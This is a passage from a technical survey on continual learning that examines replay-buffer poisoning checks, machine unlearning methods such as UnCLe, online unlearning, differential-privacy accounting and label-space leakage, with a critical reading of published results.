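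The developer can also keep clean test examples from each earlier task, stored separately from the buffer. With 100 examples per task, the margin of error on an accuracy of 70% is about 9 points, which is small enough to reveal a fall of 20 or 30 points. The developer should check accuracy on each class separately, because 77% of the traffic in the intrusion data is harmless, and a network could miss every attack and still be 77% accurate.

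It is harder to tell whether an attack caused the fall. Experience replay on CIFAR-10 had a backward transfer of $-55$ without Amnesia and $-83$ with it, so a developer who saw only the second figure might blame experience replay itself. Retraining from an earlier snapshot with a trusted sampler would give a fair comparison. Clean test examples also can't reveal a backdoor, because they don't contain the pattern that activates it.

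## Deletion requests and privacy when samples sit in a buffer

A replay buffer complicates deletion requests even when nobody has tampered with it, because replay preserves the influence of old examples that deletion is supposed to remove. The developer can easily remove a record from the buffer, but later training can restore what the model unlearned, and other stored material may still depend on the record.

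### Unlearning that does not last

In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) tested networks that alternately learn new tasks and unlearn old ones. They combined each of six unlearning methods designed for finished models with Dark Experience Replay++. In one test, they split Tiny ImageNet into 20 tasks of ten classes and made 30 requests, 18 to learn a task and 12 to unlearn one. The network received the task number, so guessing among that task's ten classes would score 10%. When the network unlearned a task, they also removed that task's examples from the buffer.

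Adhikari and colleagues tracked a network's accuracy on one task as it learned and unlearned others. Soon after the network learned the tracked task, a request to unlearn a different task sharply lowered accuracy on the tracked one with all six methods. Learning the next new task partly restored it, because the buffer still held the tracked task's examples. Accuracy kept falling and partly recovering in this way until the network had to unlearn the tracked task itself. The task's examples then left the buffer, but when the network learned five new tasks at the end, accuracy on the supposedly unlearned task rose again with five of the six methods.

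The buffer therefore explains why the network recovered the tasks it was supposed to keep, but not the final relapse. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the relapse to similarities between the new tasks and the unlearned one. Similarity alone is probably not enough, because each task has its own output layer, which stays untrained if the developer retrains the network without that task. In tests on scrambled digits and on a mix of five data sets, retrained networks ended at about 10% on the unlearned tasks. If a network does much better, the unlearning probably failed to erase something.

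The table gives the Tiny ImageNet results in per cent. Spill is how much unlearning one task changes accuracy on the others. Relapse is how much accuracy on an unlearned task changes between its unlearning and the end of the sequence. UnCLe is the method Adhikari and colleagues propose.

| Method | How it unlearns | Retained tasks | Unlearned tasks | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadTeacher | imitates a random network on the deleted data | 52.8 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
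| SalUn | changes the weights most affected by the deleted data | 58.4 | 36.0 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| JiT | smooths the model's outputs around the deleted inputs | 57.9 | 32.7 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| GKT | uses generated examples | 52.4 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 9.6 |
| SSD | shrinks parameters important for the deleted data | 39.8 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| SCRUB | moves away from the old model's predictions | 19.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
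| UnCLe | turns the task's parameters into noise | 55.2 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Accuracy on retained tasks is a poor measure of the damage, because the network learned five of the six retained tasks after the last unlearning request. The relapse figures are also hard to interpret, because they count both falls and rises in accuracy. On scrambled digits, BadTeacher had a relapse of 30.5 points but a final accuracy of only 10.2%, so most of that change must have been a fall. SalUn's main problem was that it never removed much, since its accuracy on unlearned tasks must have averaged at least 28.8% immediately after unlearning.

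### Generating a separate network for each task

UnCLe uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. Each task $t$ has an embedding $e_t$, a list of 32 numbers, from which the hypernetwork $H$ generates that task's classifier. To unlearn task $f$, the learner adjusts the hypernetwork's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert H(e_f;\phi) - z_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\lVert H(e_t;\phi) - H(e_t;\phi^*)\rVert^2,$$

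where the $z_i$ are lists of random numbers, $R$ is the set of retained tasks and $\phi^*$ is a snapshot from before the unlearning. The first term turns the unwanted classifier into noise. The second keeps the other classifiers as they were, much as a K-prior uses a snapshot to preserve predictions. Neither term needs any training data.

Deleting only the embedding would not be enough, because the hypernetwork's shared parameters still hold the knowledge. When Adhikari and colleagues replaced only the embedding with a random one, accuracy on unlearned tasks was still 62% for scrambled digits and 81% for the mix of five data sets.

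UnCLe can only unlearn whole tasks, so it can't remove one person's record while keeping the rest of the task. The evidence that it protects privacy is also weak. A membership attack did no better than guessing against UnCLe, but it also scored about 50% against SalUn on scrambled digits, where the network still had 59% accuracy on the unlearned tasks. Since the attack can fail even when the network retains this much, its failure against UnCLe doesn't show that a record is gone.

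### What a deleted example leaves behind

Soft labels for other inputs can preserve a deleted example's influence. In the three-point example from the section on K-priors, the old parameter is 0.733, and retraining without the third point gives 0.833. Suppose the learner deletes the third point but keeps the soft labels for inputs 1 and 2, which are 0.733 and 1.467. The K-prior's gradient is then $6(\theta - 0.733)$, which is still zero at the old parameter, so deleting the point does not change the model. The learner has to unlearn the point first, while it still has the input and true label, and then recompute the soft labels as 0.833 and 1.667.

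Leftover soft labels can also replace an old snapshot. Here, an observer can work out the old parameter from the label 0.733 for input 1, then compare it with the new parameter to reconstruct the deleted record. Dark Experience Replay stores its predictions at different times, so only those made after the record arrived depend on it. If the learner saves the time of each prediction, it can recompute only the affected ones.

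The learner can't simply delete a synthetic memory vector, because the vector may represent many people. In the compact memory for the same three points, the single input $\sqrt{14}$ has to become $\sqrt{5}$ after the deletion. The learner gets this value by subtracting the square of the deleted input from 14, so it needs that input. For logistic regression, it also has to recompute the sensitivity of each prediction at the new parameters.

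Subtracting a person's share from the memory can fail if the memory was too small to represent all the data. Suppose two people have the features $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the memory has room only for the first. Subtracting the second person's share would leave a curvature of $-1$ in a direction where the memory had zero curvature. Refitting the memory to all the remaining data would be exact, but a continual learner no longer has that data.

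Every snapshot saved after the record arrived also depends on it, including the $\phi^*$ that UnCLe uses. The developer has to delete these snapshots or unlearn the record from each one. Restarting from an earlier, clean snapshot would require all the later training data. Deletion therefore conflicts with poisoning defences that compare the current model with an old one.

### Online learning with deletion

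A learner that stores no data can sometimes still delete an example. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) guarantees that all models after a deletion are statistically close to those of a learner that skipped the example. The guarantee does not cover models released before the deletion, so an observer can still compare old and new versions.

Their simpler method uses ordinary online gradient descent. If two learners see the same stream but one skips the example to be deleted, that example's update creates a gap between their parameters. Both learners then update on the same later examples. If the losses are convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, these updates can't widen the gap. When the deletion request arrives, the learner adds random noise proportional to the largest gap that could remain.

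With strongly convex losses, the gap shrinks. If the curvature is at least 1 in every direction and the step size is 0.1, each update leaves at most 90% of the gap, so at most about 0.5% remains after 50 updates. Very little noise is then needed to mask it. If the losses are only convex, the gap may not shrink at all, so the noise has to mask the whole original update.

Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal's formula for the shrinkage seems to be wrong, because it depends only on the curvature and not on the step size. For a loss with a curvature of exactly 1, the formula implies that the gap vanishes after one update, but with a step size of 0.1, 90% of the gap remains. A developer who followed the formula would add too little noise. The method still works if the developer calculates the shrinkage from the actual step sizes.

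Replay breaks another assumption, that each update depends only on the current parameters and the newest example. If the learner described above replayed the record at every step until the deletion request, the gap could grow to ten times the size of one update instead of shrinking to 0.5% of it, and hiding it would take about 2,000 times as much noise.

The paper's other method takes gradient steps on all the past losses, then on the losses without the deleted examples, and then adds noise. This can reduce the noise needed, but the learner has to keep all its past data. The proof that the method remains accurate also assumes that one setting of the parameters minimises all the losses between two deletions, which is unrealistic when the data are noisy.

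### How replay uses up the privacy budget

Differentially private training usually clips each example's gradient and adds random noise. Every further use of a record reveals a little more about it and so raises the total $\epsilon$, called the privacy budget. A record stored for replay keeps adding to this total during later tasks, rather than only during its own.

*Continual Learning with Differential Privacy* (Desai, Lai and colleagues, 2021) adapts A-GEM to meet this requirement. The method splits each task's data into a training part and a part stored in memory as a separate block. At each step, the learner clips and adds noise to both the new gradient and the memory's gradient. A-GEM's projection uses no extra privacy budget because it works only with these two noisy gradients.

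If the learner used every block during every later task, the budget for task $i$ after $T$ tasks would be

$$\epsilon_i + (T - i)\,\epsilon'_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ covers the task's own training and $\epsilon'_i$ covers the use of its block during one later task. With 17 tasks, $\epsilon_i = 0.85$ and $\epsilon'_i = 1.47$, the first task's budget would be 24.4, which gives practically no protection. Desai and colleagues instead pick one block at random at each step and calculate a budget of $\epsilon_i + \epsilon'_i = 2.32$ for each task, however many tasks follow. Added over all 17 tasks, this comes to 39.4.

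This calculation probably understates the privacy loss. The learner picks the first task's block at every step of the second task, half the steps of the third, and so on, which adds up to 3.4 tasks' worth of use. The proof doesn't show why the additional use adds no privacy loss. In *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024) also point out that the accounting does not strictly match the definition of privacy that Desai and colleagues use. Their own version of the method counts the memory's privacy loss for all $T - 1$ later tasks.

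Accuracy fell sharply even with the lower estimate. On 17 tasks of scrambled digits, accuracy was 47.5% with $\epsilon_i = 0.85$, compared with 79.3% for A-GEM without privacy. On 17 CIFAR-100 tasks, it was 31.9% with $\epsilon_i = 1.0$, compared with 58.1%. In both cases $\epsilon'_i$ was 1.47 and $\delta$ was 0.0001.

One likely reason is that the noise hides the direction of the memory's gradient. The digit network had about 269,000 parameters, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each gives a noise vector with a length of about 52. Clipping limits each example's gradient to a length of 0.1. Even if the gradients of 50 stored images pointed the same way and the learner added noise only once to their sum, the result would typically be about 84 degrees from the true direction, close to the 90 degrees at which A-GEM's correction has no effect.

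Forgetting on the digits was worse with the larger privacy budget, averaging 0.40 with $\epsilon_i = 0.85$ and 0.80 with $\epsilon_i = 1.30$, compared with 0.17 without privacy. The noise level was the same throughout, so the larger budget probably reflects longer training, during which the learner had little protection against forgetting.

### Labels that reveal a record

A classifier's list of labels can reveal a record even if training protects the parameters. Tobaben and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier with the labels "Healthy" and "Type 1". If one new patient's record adds "Type 2", anyone who sees the new list knows that such a patient is in the data. They prove that a list taken directly from the data can't satisfy differential privacy for any $\epsilon$ with $\delta$ below 1. Continual learners are especially exposed because new labels keep arriving. Deletion can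 leak the same information if retraining without the only such patient removes the label.

One remedy is to use a public list of labels that doesn't depend on the data, and drop any label not on it or replace it with a broader one. The other is to add noise to the number of examples in each class and release only labels whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. This protects rare labels by usually leaving them out. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, a class with fewer than 13 examples has at least a 99% chance of being dropped, so the classifier would be unlikely to learn to recognise a very rare disease.

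Tobaben and colleagues tested both remedies with two learners without a buffer. Both learners start from an image network pretrained on data they assume to be public. One keeps a noisy sum of the network's features for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose sum is closest in direction to the image's features. The other trains a small set of added parameters for each task. The table gives median final accuracy in per cent on ten tasks, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. The public lists were 1,000 times as long as necessary.

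| Data set | $\epsilon$ | Class sums, noisy threshold | Class sums, public list | Added parameters, noisy threshold | Added parameters, public list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 1 | – | 10.1 | – | 27.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 8 | 55.9 | 46.8 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The public list hurts the class sums because every sum receives new noise in all ten tasks, even when its class has no new examples. But the noisy threshold works badly when classes are spread thinly over many tasks. With half the CIFAR-100 classes spread evenly over all ten tasks and $\epsilon = 1$, the class sums fell to 44.2% with the threshold and stayed at 73.2% with the public list.

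Both learners beat an improved version of the method of Desai and colleagues on both data sets. The older method used the same pretrained network and had a buffer of 10% of the training data. This suggests that replay is a poor use of a small privacy budget when a good public network is available. But the budgets don't include the privacy lost in tuning the settings, and they assume each person's data appear in only one task. By the simplest bound, a patient whose records appear in all ten tasks would have a total $\epsilon$ of 10 instead of 1.

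Differential privacy for the released models also doesn't protect the buffer itself, so Tobaben and colleagues keep only noisy results between tasks.

### Whether buffered examples are easier to identify

No published membership-inference test appears to compare buffered examples with unbuffered ones from the same task. Replay should make stored examples easier to identify, because the model trains on them repeatedly and membership attacks exploit the difference between a model's behaviour on training data and on new data. GEM showed such a difference, losing much less accuracy on its stored images than on test images.

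Other research provides only indirect evidence. Geambasu and colleagues (2023) improve membership attacks by combining information from several versions of an updated model. A continual learner routinely produces such versions. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the replay buffer as a source of noise that makes an attack harder to design. It studies agents that learn from their own experience, and nearly all their training data pass through the buffer, so it does not compare buffered examples with unbuffered ones.

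How examples are chosen for the buffer could increase the privacy risk. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that the examples a model memorises most strongly are also the most likely to be forgotten, and that estimating memorisation can help choose which examples to store. Memorised examples are often unusual, so a buffer chosen this way might keep the records that most need protection.

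Reservoir sampling would make a direct test fairly easy, because it keeps a random subset of the examples. Researchers could train a learner, attack the final model, and compare the attack's AUC for stored and discarded examples from each task. They could then remove the stored examples, continue training, and measure how long any difference lasts.
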